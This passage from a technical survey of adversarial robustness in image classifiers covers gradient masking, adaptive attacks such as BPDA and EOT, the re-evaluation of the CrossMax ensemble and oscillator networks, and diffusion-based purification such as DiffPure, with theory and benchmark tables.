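| Vardi and colleagues | Nearly orthogonal points, fewer than the input dimension | Two-layer ReLU, logistic or exponential loss, gradient flow | Fragile at the training points |
| Frei and colleagues | Many clusters with nearly orthogonal centers, both classes well represented | The same | Fragile on new examples |
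| Min and Vidal (2024) | Tight clusters with orthogonal centers | Two-layer pReLU with hand-written weights | Robust on new examples |
| Min and Vidal (2025) | The same, with equally many examples per cluster | Two-layer pReLU with p > 2, squared loss, very small and balanced initial weights, gradient flow | Training finds a nearly optimal robust classifier |

None of these theorems covers deep networks or photographs. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues' perturbation also worked on almost all examples in much larger datasets than their theorem covers. However, when Min and Vidal trained pReLU networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, robustness increased with p, and clean accuracy rose slightly. But the neurons didn't learn individual digits, so the explanation that works for the clusters doesn't fully account for this improvement.

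The labels can matter as well as the activation function. *Feature Averaging* (2024) compares networks trained with two broad classes and with ten finer ones, on artificial data and on CIFAR-10. The neurons blend features when there are two classes and separate them when there are ten. Finer labels make gradient descent more likely to end at a more robust network, but they don't guarantee it, since some networks classify all the finer classes perfectly and are still fragile.

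For well-separated clusters, the most accurate classifier is nearly the rule that picks the closest center, which is also about as robust as any classifier can be. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong and many weak numbers, the most accurate classifier is fragile. Clean-only training has much better prospects if photographs resemble the clusters, because improving accuracy then leads to nearly the same classifier as improving robustness. Photographs probably resemble each model in some respects, and none of these theorems shows which resemblance matters more.

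### What robustness to unknown changes requires

Dai's bound describes what a network needs without assuming any particular kind of data. Write the classifier as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h extracts features and g turns them into class scores. Suppose the outputs of g change at most σ times as fast as its inputs, and the loss at most ρ times as fast as the outputs of g. Let V(h, T) be the variation of the features as defined for Dai's training penalty, but taken over T instead of S. The bound is

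L_T(f) ≤ L_S(f) + ρ · σ · V(h, T)

The proof compares the worst image in T(x) with the worst image in S(x). Both lie in T(x), so their features differ by at most V(h, T) on average, and g and the loss multiply this difference by at most ρσ.

Clean-only training is the special case in which S(x) contains only x, so L_S is the ordinary loss on clean images. Suppose this loss is 0.05, ρσ = 1 and V(h, T) = 0.2. The average loss under any attack in T is then at most 0.25. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so at most 0.25/0.69 ≈ 36% of images can be misclassified, and robust accuracy is at least 64%. With V(h, T) = 2, the same calculation gives no guarantee, although the network might still be robust. Shrinking all the features doesn't improve the bound, because g then has to magnify them again.

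So the features must stay nearly constant under every change the attacker may make, and still differ enough between classes to keep the clean loss low. But nobody can compute V(h, T) without knowing T, so Dai measures the variation under S and assumes that the variation under T can't be much larger. This works only if S contains some changes, because with S(x) = {x} the measured variation is zero for every network, however fragile.

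The loss on clean images doesn't depend on how the features behave around those images, so ordinary training doesn't directly make them stable there. A clean-only defense has to add that stability another way. It can build it into the architecture, process the image before classifying it, model the images of each class, or average predictions over random noise. Each method makes assumptions about which changes to an image matter, and a wrong choice may add no robustness. Habibi and colleagues' pretraining method added nearly 12 points to the measured robust accuracy of an unusual architecture made of coupled oscillators, but an ordinary ResNet pretrained the same way had almost no robustness.

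## Architectures trained on clean images, and attacks built to defeat them

The most direct way to make a classifier more stable is to change how the network computes and then train it on clean images as usual. Several such designs have scored well under standard attacks. A design can score well because it makes the network's answers more stable, or because it disrupts the gradients that attacks use to find adversarial examples. In the second case, the adversarial examples still exist and a better attack finds them. Most designs that researchers have examined closely scored well mainly because they disrupted gradients.

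### How a network can hide its adversarial examples

The cat-and-dog classifier shows how easily this happens. Suppose its developer adds a final step that rounds the score to the nearest thousandth. The worst change within 8/255 still takes the score from 0.5 to about −0.46, so the classifier is as fragile as before. But the gradient of the rounded score is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to move in. Anyone who tested the classifier only with PGD would wrongly conclude that it was robust.

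This is gradient masking again, the effect that misled the attacks on Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which the design of a defense can cause it:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defense rounds, applies thresholds or runs into numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients** differ from run to run, because the defense makes random choices while it classifies.
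- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when a defense runs a network many times in a row and feeds each output into the next run. The gradient through the whole chain shrinks toward zero or grows out of control.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that were said to withstand white-box attacks but had no proof of robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking, which deprives an attacker of useful gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defenses both used adversarial training.

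### BPDA: a smooth stand-in on the way back

Computing a gradient takes two passes through the network. The forward pass runs the image through the layers to get the loss. The backward pass multiplies the slopes of the layers together, from the loss back to the image, so a single layer with a slope of zero makes the whole gradient zero.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the forward pass unchanged, but on the backward pass it replaces a layer that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly. The easiest case is a defense that compresses the image as a JPEG before classifying it. Compression barely changes the image, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if this step had a slope of 1. This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps.

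Thermometer encoding needs a more specific stand-in. This defense turns every pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.69. The slope is zero between thresholds. Athalye and colleagues used this function for entry k on the backward pass:

min( max(x − k/10, 0), 1 )

It has a slope of 1 where x is above the threshold. The encoding's designers had measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255 for a network trained only on clean images. BPDA reduced that accuracy to 0%.

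### EOT: averaging over random runs

Expectation over transformation (EOT) corrects for randomness. If r stands for the random choices in one run, the attacker wants the gradient of the average output, which equals the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E_r[ f_r(x) ] = E_r[ ∇ₓ f_r(x) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x)

If the random error in a gradient value is typically ten times the true value, a single run gives the right sign about 54% of the time. Averaging 20 runs raises this to about 67%, and 100 runs to about 84%. So the 20 runs in AutoAttack's randomized version are enough for some defenses but far too few for those with very noisy gradients.

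One of the 2018 defenses randomly resized each ImageNet picture and padded it with zeros. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, counting only images the network had originally classified correctly. They dismissed a stronger attack, which would cover more of the random choices, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran that attack using expectation over transformation (EOT), and accuracy fell to 0%. Another defense switched off neurons at random, and its designers had tested it with a single-step gradient attack. A longer attack that averaged gradients over ten runs at every step reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% with perturbations of about 8/255.

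Averaging gradients also helps attackers against deterministic networks with a jagged loss. A layer in a k-winners-take-all network keeps its k largest values and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values survive, so the loss stays level for a short distance, jumps, and levels off again. The designers chose this layer to invalidate the gradient. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that changing the image by less than 0.1% of the brightness range could make the loss jump. At each of 100 attack steps, they averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points around the image, for a total of two million gradients per image.

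| k-winners-take-all network, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Designers' accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the averaged attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 13.1% | 0% |
| Trained adversarially | 50.0% | 0.16% |

Ordinary adversarial training at the same budget gives close to 50%, so the new layer made adversarial training worse by weakening the attack used during training. Thermometer encoding had the same effect. In Athalye and colleagues' tests, adversarial training scored 47% without it and 30% with it.

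### Attacking a simplified copy

A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on one network, the source, and tries them on another, the target. It needs no gradients from the target, so gradient masking can't stop it. But transfer attacks are usually weak, because two networks with the same architecture can have quite different internal features if they started from different random weights. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A defense that survives one may still have very little robustness.

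Adversarial examples transfer much better when the source model is almost identical to the target. A white-box attacker can copy the defense, including its weights, remove or replace the part that spoils the gradients, run PGD on the copy, and submit the results to the real defense. Tramèr and colleagues examined a 2019 defense that ended with log(exp(y)), which equals y in exact arithmetic but made the gradients unstable when run on a computer. Deleting this step was enough to break the defense.

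This differs from BPDA, which always runs the real defense on the forward pass. Neither approach is better in general. Replacing the layer on both passes was many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding, but using a simplified copy of the ensemble described below worked better than attacking the ensemble directly.

### Warning signs

A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can. A larger budget also includes every change that a smaller one allows. When measurements contradict these facts, the attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs:

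- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- A black-box or transfer attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks don't.
- A much larger budget doesn't lead to many more successful attacks.

In its original evaluation, the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% under examples transferred from another network. This gap was a clear sign that the white-box figure was too high. Even 67% was a large overestimate, since BPDA later reduced accuracy to 30%.

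A defense can also be weak without showing any of these signs. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning sign in the tests of a detector that rejects an image if the classifier's scores change too much when random noise is added. PGD tends to produce images on which the classifier is unusually confident, and the detector caught most of them. Averaging PGD's gradients over the noise helped only a little, because PGD still maximized the classifier's confidence. The attack that worked used PGD to match the class scores of a clean image from another class. Combined with averaging, it fooled the classifier every time, and the detector never caught it.

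This detector was one of 13 defenses from three leading conferences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. Almost no defense papers in 2017 used adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defense, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did in 2020. Many teams, however, reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. All 13 defenses lost much of their reported accuracy to attacks built from known tools. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy worked on all of the defenses.

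AutoAttack, published the same year, automates a good set of attacks but has the same limitation. To show this, Boytsov (2025) built randomized ensembles that were far less robust than they appeared. One ensemble, which included adversarially trained networks, scored 90.8% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack. An architecture trained only on clean images that scores 70% under AutoAttack might therefore have almost any true robustness below 70%.

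### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The best-documented recent case is the defense in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), which was inspired by human vision. People's eyes make constant small movements, and an object looks sharper or blurrier depending on where its image falls on the retina, so people recognize it from many slightly different views rather than one still frame. The defense imitates this by giving the network several noisy versions of each picture, and then combines the class predictions from many of the network's layers.

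1. It shrinks a 32×32 image to 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels, and also keeps the full-size version.
2. It adds random noise to each version, enlarges the small ones to 32×32 again, and adds more noise. It also shifts each version by up to three pixels and slightly varies the contrast and color.
3. It stacks the four versions into one input with 12 color channels instead of three.
4. A ResNet-152, pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on clean CIFAR images, processes this stack. Small linear classifiers attached to several inner layers each give a score to every class.
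5. A rule called CrossMax combines these scores into one answer.

The defense uses inner layers because their features still look mostly like those of a dog when an ordinary attack makes the network's final layer label a dog as a car. An attacker who wants to fool a vote among the layers has to fool many of them at once.

Averaging the votes would leave an opening, because an attacker could push one layer's score for the wrong class so high that it outweighs all the others. CrossMax is meant to prevent this. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so an extravagant bid doesn't set the price. CrossMax works in three steps:

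1. For each layer, subtract that layer's highest score from all its scores. Every layer's favorite class now has a score of 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, take the third-highest of the remaining scores. The class with the highest result wins.

In this invented five-layer example, an attack has fooled only layer 5. Each cell gives the scores for cat, dog and frog, in that order.

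| Layer | Original scores | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −2, −2 |
| 2 | 5, 2.5, 0.5 | 0, −2.5, −4.5 | 0, −2.5, −2.5 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 0, −1, −2 | 0, −1, 0 |
| 4 | 4, 1, 2 | 0, −3, −2 | 0, −3, 0 |
| 5 | 0, 20, 0 | −20, 0, −20 | −20, 0, −18 |
| Result | Mean: 3.2, 5.5, 0.7 | | Third-highest: 0, −2, −2 |

Averaging the original scores gives "dog", because of layer 5 alone. CrossMax gives "cat".

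The same example shows why CrossMax is hard to attack with gradients. Four layers score "cat" highest, so the first step sets their cat scores to exactly 0, and they stay at 0 if the image changes slightly. The final cat score therefore has no gradient. The final dog score depends only on layer 1, which holds third place, so its gradient contains no information about how to fool layers 2, 3 and 4. Once PGD has raised the dog score in layer 1 a little, another layer takes third place and the gradient changes abruptly.

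Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. At the time, the CIFAR-10 figure was comparable with the top three models on RobustBench, and the CIFAR-100 figure was about five points above the best. They also noted that attacks on their model changed images in ways people could interpret. For example, a blank image optimized toward a class came to look like that class. They proposed that models whose attacks are interpretable in this way will generally be robust, and called this the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis.

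### A broken attack and its correction

In November 2024, Jie Zhang and three colleagues reported that an adaptive attack reduced the defense's accuracy to nearly zero. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each limited to changes of 8/255 from the previous round's result rather than from the original image. Fort (2025) reran the code and reported in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the total change reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds allowed up to 160/255, about 63% of the brightness range.

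Zhang's team acknowledged the error in December 2024. The corrected paper adds results from another team that had been attacking the same defense. It reports that the perturbations were 10 times too large, while Fort says up to 20 times. The new attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks that they stay within the perturbation budget and tests them against the original defense.

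The corrected paper also includes two tests that could have helped the designers spot the problem. The first is a plot of the loss around an image, which is full of spikes when the defense's randomness is on. When the randomness is off, the plot is smooth but has a dip that can trap an attack. Averaging over many runs removes most of the spikes, though small ones remain.

The other is a unit test for attacks. The tester retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. A sound attack should find one for every image. The designers' original attack passed only 60% of the time.

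Zhang and colleagues trained the defense with its published code because the larger models behind the 72% figure were not public. The table shows how accuracy fell as they improved the attack, keeping perturbations within 8/255 throughout.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers' scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
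| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more runs and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| APGD on the copy, with EOT and 1,000 steps | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Best of the PGD and APGD attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The decisive step was attacking a copy of the network that used a plain average in place of CrossMax. Images designed to fool this copy fooled the real defense more often than a direct attack did. If CrossMax had added real robustness, many of those images would have failed against it. To get past local dips in the loss, the APGD attack searched within three times the budget at first, then twice the budget, and within 8/255 for the last 40% of its steps, so the final images obeyed the limit.

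These figures come from 100 test images, so the 10.9% has a margin of error of about six points. The drop from 61.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

Fort replied that the defense still provides useful robustness. With a stronger model that combines all 54 available layers, he measured over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under his own adaptive attack. The 13.6% was for a smaller model, so the two results don't conflict. But Fort called his figure preliminary, and a better attack might lower it. Even if it holds, it is less than half the 44.78% of the best adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench.

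He also argued that some of the successful attacks shouldn't count as failures. At a lecture, he showed the audience a picture of a house that the model classified as "road" after an attack, and a picture of the sea that it classified as "mountain". Given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the same wrong answers as the model. This is a fair objection to fixed budgets, but two selected images can't show how often an attack changes what people see. In Bartoldson and colleagues' test, this happened for only about one image in ten, whereas the adaptive attack fools this defense on most of the images the defense normally classifies correctly. Zhang and colleagues found recognizable changes in some of their own adversarial examples, such as a cat that had become more like a dog, but not in others.

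The defense is therefore a counterexample to at least the strong form of the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis. ME-Net, a 2019 defense, also produced interpretable perturbations but had little robustness. Interpretable gradients are poor evidence that a network is robust, even though robust networks often have them.

Jabary (2025) separately tried a similar design in the thesis *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, combining classifiers on the inner layers of a ResNet with noise during training. Jabary concludes that such "zero-cost robustness" cannot be achieved without adversarial training.

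### Oscillating neurons

The highest accuracy published for a clean-only architecture comes from a network built on a very different principle. Its units behave like coupled oscillators, which can fall into step as the pendulums of clocks on the same wall sometimes do. In 1975 the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto described such systems with a simple equation. If θᵢ is the angle of oscillator i, it changes at the rate

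dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ · sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

The number ωᵢ is the oscillator's own speed, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to oscillator j. A positive Jᵢⱼ pulls the two toward the same angle, and a negative one pushes them toward opposite angles.

Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, made a neural network (AKOrN) from a generalized version of this equation. Each oscillator xᵢ is a list of N numbers with total length 1. With N = 2 it is a point on a circle, as in Kuramoto's model, and with N = 4 it is a point on a sphere in four dimensions. One update is

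Δxᵢ = Ωᵢxᵢ + Proj( cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ )

xᵢ ← (xᵢ + γΔxᵢ) / ‖xᵢ + γΔxᵢ‖

- Ωᵢ is a learned matrix that rotates the oscillator.
- cᵢ comes from the image, or from the previous block of the network, and pulls the oscillator in a fixed direction.
- Jᵢⱼ is now a learned matrix that says how oscillator j pulls on oscillator i.
- Proj removes the part of the pull that points along xᵢ itself, so only the sideways part remains.
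- γ is the step size. Dividing by the length puts the oscillator back on the circle or sphere.

The version for CIFAR-10 has three blocks with three updates each. After each block, a readout step adds up the oscillators with learned weights and takes the lengths of the sums. Turning all the oscillators by the same angle doesn't change these lengths, so only their relative positions matter. When an attack disturbs some oscillators, their neighbors are supposed to pull them back into alignment.

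Miyato and colleagues trained on clean images with ordinary random alterations. They tested the oscillator networks with AutoAttack and EOT at 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| AKOrN with convolutions, N = 2 | 88.91% | 58.91% |
| AKOrN with convolutions and attention, N = 2 | 91.23% | 51.56% |
| The same, N = 4 | 93.51% | 0.00% |
| Similar network with repeated ordinary convolutions | 93.46% | 0.00% |
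| ResNet trained with Gaussian noise | 83.9% | 25.5% |

The ResNet in the last row is a useful baseline because it is an ordinary network that reached about 25% robust accuracy when trained with enough random noise, though with lower clean accuracy. The oscillator networks with N = 2 had about twice that robust accuracy, but the robustness disappeared with N = 4.

The projection has an equally large effect. In a separate comparison, a network with the projection scored 84.6% on clean images and 64.9% under attack. Without it, clean accuracy rose to 89.9% and accuracy under attack fell to 0.1%. According to Miyato and colleagues, removing the projection changes only how far each oscillator turns in an update.

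That can still make a big difference. Suppose γ = 1 and the total pull on an oscillator has length 10 and points 30 degrees away from it. Without the projection, the oscillator turns by about 27 degrees and almost lines up with the pull. With the projection, it turns by about 79 degrees and overshoots by 49. At the next update it overshoots in the other direction, and it keeps swinging back and forth. The pulls in a trained network may be weaker, but Miyato and colleagues observed that the oscillators fluctuate noisily from one update to the next when N = 2. Such swings might make the network insensitive to small changes in the image. They might also give it a jagged loss that misleads attacks, as in the k-winners-take-all network.

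### Predictive pretraining

Habibi and colleagues kept the oscillator network with N = 2 and added a first stage of training without labels. They call the combination Oscillatory Predictive Learning. The first stage uses a method named X-PhiNet:

1. Take a clean CIFAR image and make two randomly altered versions of it, for example with different crops and colors.
2. Compute the network's features z₁ and z₂ for the two versions.
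3. Train a small predictor to guess z₂ from z₁ and z₁ from z₂. If h₁ and h₂ are the guesses made from z₁ and z₂, the loss is −½ · [cos(h₁, z₂) + cos(h₂, z₁)], where cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of features.
4. Train a further predictor to recover the features of the unaltered image, with a squared-error loss.
5. After each update, move a slow copy of the network 1% of the way toward the current weights. This averages out short-term fluctuations in training.

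After 400 rounds they keep the slow copy, attach a classifier and train for another 400 rounds on the labelled images. The oscillators start from random positions each time the network classifies an image, so the main test is AutoAttack's randomized version with 20 runs per gradient.

| Network, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack's randomized version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% |
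| ResNet-50 with predictive pretraining | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| Oscillators, N = 2, no pretraining | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| Oscillators, N = 2, with pretraining | 86.81% | 76.63% |
| The same, five updates per block instead of three | 65.36% | 54.05% |
| Oscillators, N = 4, with pretraining | 92.06% | 0.03% |

The 76.63% is the average of five separately trained networks, which varied by about 0.8 points. On CIFAR-100, the method scored 50.44%. Both scores are higher than the 75.28% and 44.78% of the best adversarially trained models on RobustBench, but those models faced all four attacks in standard AutoAttack, while this method faced the randomized version, which uses only two. Habibi and colleagues also compare their result with DiffPure's original 71.29%, which later attacks on diffusion purifiers have lowered considerably.

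The pretraining method matters a good deal. Robust accuracy was 74.80% with SimSiam, a similar predictive method, but only 46.15% with BYOL, another such method. Without any pretraining it was 64.98%.

### How much of the 76.63% is real

Some of the evidence favors the defense. PGD leaves 79.80% accuracy with 10 steps, 77.90% with 20, 76.51% with 50 and 76.10% with 100, so more steps help the attacker, as expected. A version of the attack without random starting positions left 76.81%, so too few random runs are unlikely to explain the result. On all 15 kinds of common corruption in a standard test set, the network is also more accurate than the one without pretraining, with an average of 82.61% compared with 80.69%.

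Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, leaves accuracy at 81.81%. A black-box attack should do worse than a white-box one, so Habibi and colleagues take this as a good sign. But when a classifier's scores vary from run to run, a useless alteration will sometimes look helpful, and Square Attack will keep it. The attack may therefore be weaker than usual here.

The transfer test gives the opposite result. Habibi and colleagues computed adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50, which has a completely different design, and tried them on the oscillator networks.

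| Network | White-box accuracy (AutoAttack's randomized version) | Accuracy on examples from a ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillators, no pretraining | 64.98% | 67.05% |
| Oscillators with pretraining | 76.63% | 70.59% |

The transfer attack, which uses no knowledge of the pretrained network's weights, fools it on about 19% of the images it normally classifies correctly, while the white-box attack fools it on only about 12%. The same happens with ℓ2 changes, where accuracy is 82.11% under PGD and 78.52% on transferred examples. A transfer attack that outperforms a white-box attack is a classic sign of gradient masking. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the accuracy further.

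Without pretraining, the white-box attack lowered accuracy more than the transfer attack did, as expected. Pretraining raised accuracy by 11.65 points under the white-box attack but by only 3.54 points under the transfer attack. This suggests that much of the apparent gain from pretraining comes from gradients that are harder for an attack to follow.

True robust accuracy can't be much above 70.59%, since a known attack already lowers accuracy to that level. Trying both attacks on every image would lower it at least as much, and probably more. If the two attacks fooled the network on entirely different images, accuracy would fall to about 60%. Thermometer encoding shows how far true robust accuracy can be below the transfer result.

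The sudden collapse at N = 4 has two plausible explanations. Habibi and colleagues suggest that oscillators on a circle are so tightly coupled that single features can't follow an attack, and that extra dimensions let the attack get around this. The other is that the networks with N = 2 are nearly as fragile as the rest, and their noisy updates merely hide it. Clean accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, because a truly robust network and a poorly fitted one could both lose a few points. Two training runs with identical listed settings also had robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%, so either the paper lists a setting incorrectly or training can end in a much more fragile network.

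No independent re-evaluation of either oscillator network appears to have been published by early December 2026. A natural first test would use the approach that worked against CrossMax. An attacker could copy the trained network and use smaller steps or remove the projection so that the copy's oscillators settle smoothly. The attacker could then run PGD on the copy, averaging many gradients, and test the resulting images on the original. The attack could also start from the examples that already transfer from a ResNet-50.

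## Purification, or cleaning the image before classifying it

Purification puts another system, the purifier, in front of an ordinary classifier, whereas the architectures above change how the classifier itself computes. The purifier turns each incoming image into a similar one that looks like a natural photograph, and the classifier labels the new image. If this removes the perturbation, the attack fails.

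Purification suits clean-only training well because a purifier has to learn what natural images look like, which it can do from clean photographs, even without labels. Training it doesn't require knowing which attack to expect. The classifier needs no retraining, and one purifier can protect several classifiers.

### From autoencoders to diffusion models

MagNet (2017) used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuild the image from that list. An autoencoder trained on clean images tends to lose details it hasn't learned, such as a faint adversarial pattern. MagNet also rejected images that it rebuilt badly. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke the defense the same year.

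Defense-GAN (2018) used a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures. For each incoming image, the defense searched for the numbers whose picture came closest and passed that picture to the classifier. Its performance was limited by the generator, and generators of the time often couldn't closely match varied photographs. Defense-GAN was the one defense that Athalye and colleagues broke only partly, but they tested it on handwritten digits, which are easy to generate.

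*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which replaced the generator with a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, under an attack that combined BPDA with EOT, DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy. Two purifiers from 2021 kept 54.90% and 70.01%, and two from 2018 and 2019 kept 9% and 15%.

### How DiffPure works

DiffPure needs a diffusion model trained on clean images. It also needs one setting, the noise level t*, which ranges from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise).

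1. Mix the incoming image with Gaussian noise of level t*, as in the diffusion model's training.
2. Run the diffusion model backward from t* to 0 in many small steps. Each step removes some of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Classify the result.

At t* = 0.1, which takes about 100 denoising steps, a pixel value is typically off by about 43 on the 0–255 brightness scale, while the attack changes it by at most 8.

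The protection has to come from the second step, denoising, because the added noise changes the score much less than the attack does. In the cat-and-dog example, noise of this size typically moves the score by about 0.09, while the attack moves it by 0.96, because the effects of the noise mostly cancel out and those of the attack add up. The denoiser can't recover fine detail from a grainy picture, so it fills in plausible detail instead, which removes some of the perturbation along with the original detail.

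A larger t* makes the denoiser replace more of the image, which removes more of the perturbation but also more of what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Nie and colleagues found that as t* grew, clean accuracy fell steadily, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. The best value was 0.075 for ℓ∞ attacks, 0.1 for ℓ2 attacks and 0.15 for StAdv, which shifts pixels. Their main tests, however, used 0.1 against ℓ∞ attacks and 0.075 against ℓ2 attacks. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has to choose one value, preferably without looking at results under attack.

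*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets the noise level separately for each image, using the size of the diffusion model's score. The score is a vector that points in the direction of change that would make the image more probable. DiffPure is the special case in which every image gets the same noise level, t*.

### What DiffPure's theorems show

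Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noise of level t, and q_t the same for attacked images. Nie and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, shrinks as t increases:

∂/∂t D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t) ≤ 0

Adding noise makes clean and attacked images harder to tell apart, but the theorem doesn't give the rate, and at the noise levels in use the effect grows slowly. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attack that changes every value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74. Noise at t* = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 0.17 in any direction, so the attacked image is still about ten standard deviations from the clean one along the direction of the attack. Reducing that to one standard deviation would take noise with a standard deviation of 1.74, which would destroy almost all of the picture.

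The theorem also compares whole collections of images, while accuracy depends on individual ones, so a small divergence doesn't guarantee correct labels. If an attack turned every cat picture into a natural dog picture and every dog picture into a natural cat picture, the collection would look the same and the divergence would be zero, but every label would be wrong. No small perturbation can do this to real photographs.

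A second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean image x. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖perturbation‖ + √(e^{2γ(t*)} − 1) · C_δ + γ(t*) · C_s

Here γ grows with t*, C_δ depends on the number of pixel values and on δ, and C_s reflects an assumed limit on the diffusion model's output. t* shouldn't be too large because the last two terms grow with it. But the right-hand side is never smaller than the perturbation, so the theorem can't show that purification brings an image closer to the original. For a CIFAR image at t* = 0.1 and 95% probability, the first two terms alone total about 15.5, nearly nine times the length of the perturbation.

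### How 71% became 46%

DiffPure's first results were better than those of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it kept 71.29% accuracy with a large classifier, WideResNet-70-16, while the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data had 66.60%. With a ResNet-50 and a single t* of 0.125, it kept 70.0% under ℓ∞ attacks, 70.9% under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1, and 55.0% under StAdv. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% under the same three attacks.

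All these figures depend on the gradient that the attack followed. Computing the exact gradient through 100 denoising steps requires the intermediate results of every step, which don't fit in a GPU's memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation and stores almost nothing. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, pointed out that this gradient is exact in theory but in practice depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. They instead removed the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, typically five, and computed the gradient of this shortened purifier directly. This gradient is exact only for a slightly different defense, but it made the attack much stronger. With the smaller WideResNet-28-10, DiffPure's accuracy under PGD was 74.38% with the adjoint gradient and 46.84%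 with the new one.

They also found that AutoAttack was the weaker choice here. It left DiffPure at 63.60%, even with the better gradient.

GDMP, a guided version of diffusion purification, lost even more. At each denoising step, it pulls the image toward the input to preserve its content. Its accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA, but Lee and Kim reduced it to 24.06%. Without guidance, accuracy under attack was 38.44%. With guidance based on structural similarity instead, clean accuracy rose to 93.75%, but accuracy under attack was only 6.88%. Guidance that preserves more of the input apparently also preserves more of the attack.

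*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) handled the memory problem differently, by storing only the image after each step. During the backward pass, it recomputed one step at a time, took its gradient and discarded the rest, so memory use hardly grew with the number of steps. To address the vanishing and exploding gradients of such long chains, it also added a term to the attack that rewards pushing the partly denoised images away from the corresponding noisy ones, so some of the gradient signal enters halfway along the chain.

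Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) also used full gradients in *ADBM*, but kept the attack simple, with 200 PGD steps and 20 random runs per gradient. Doubling either number made no real difference.

| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack with the adjoint gradient (2022) | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| PGD through a shortened purifier (2023) | 46.84% | 51.13% |
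| DiffAttack (2023) | 46.88% | 45.31% |
| PGD with full gradients (2024) | – | 45.83% |

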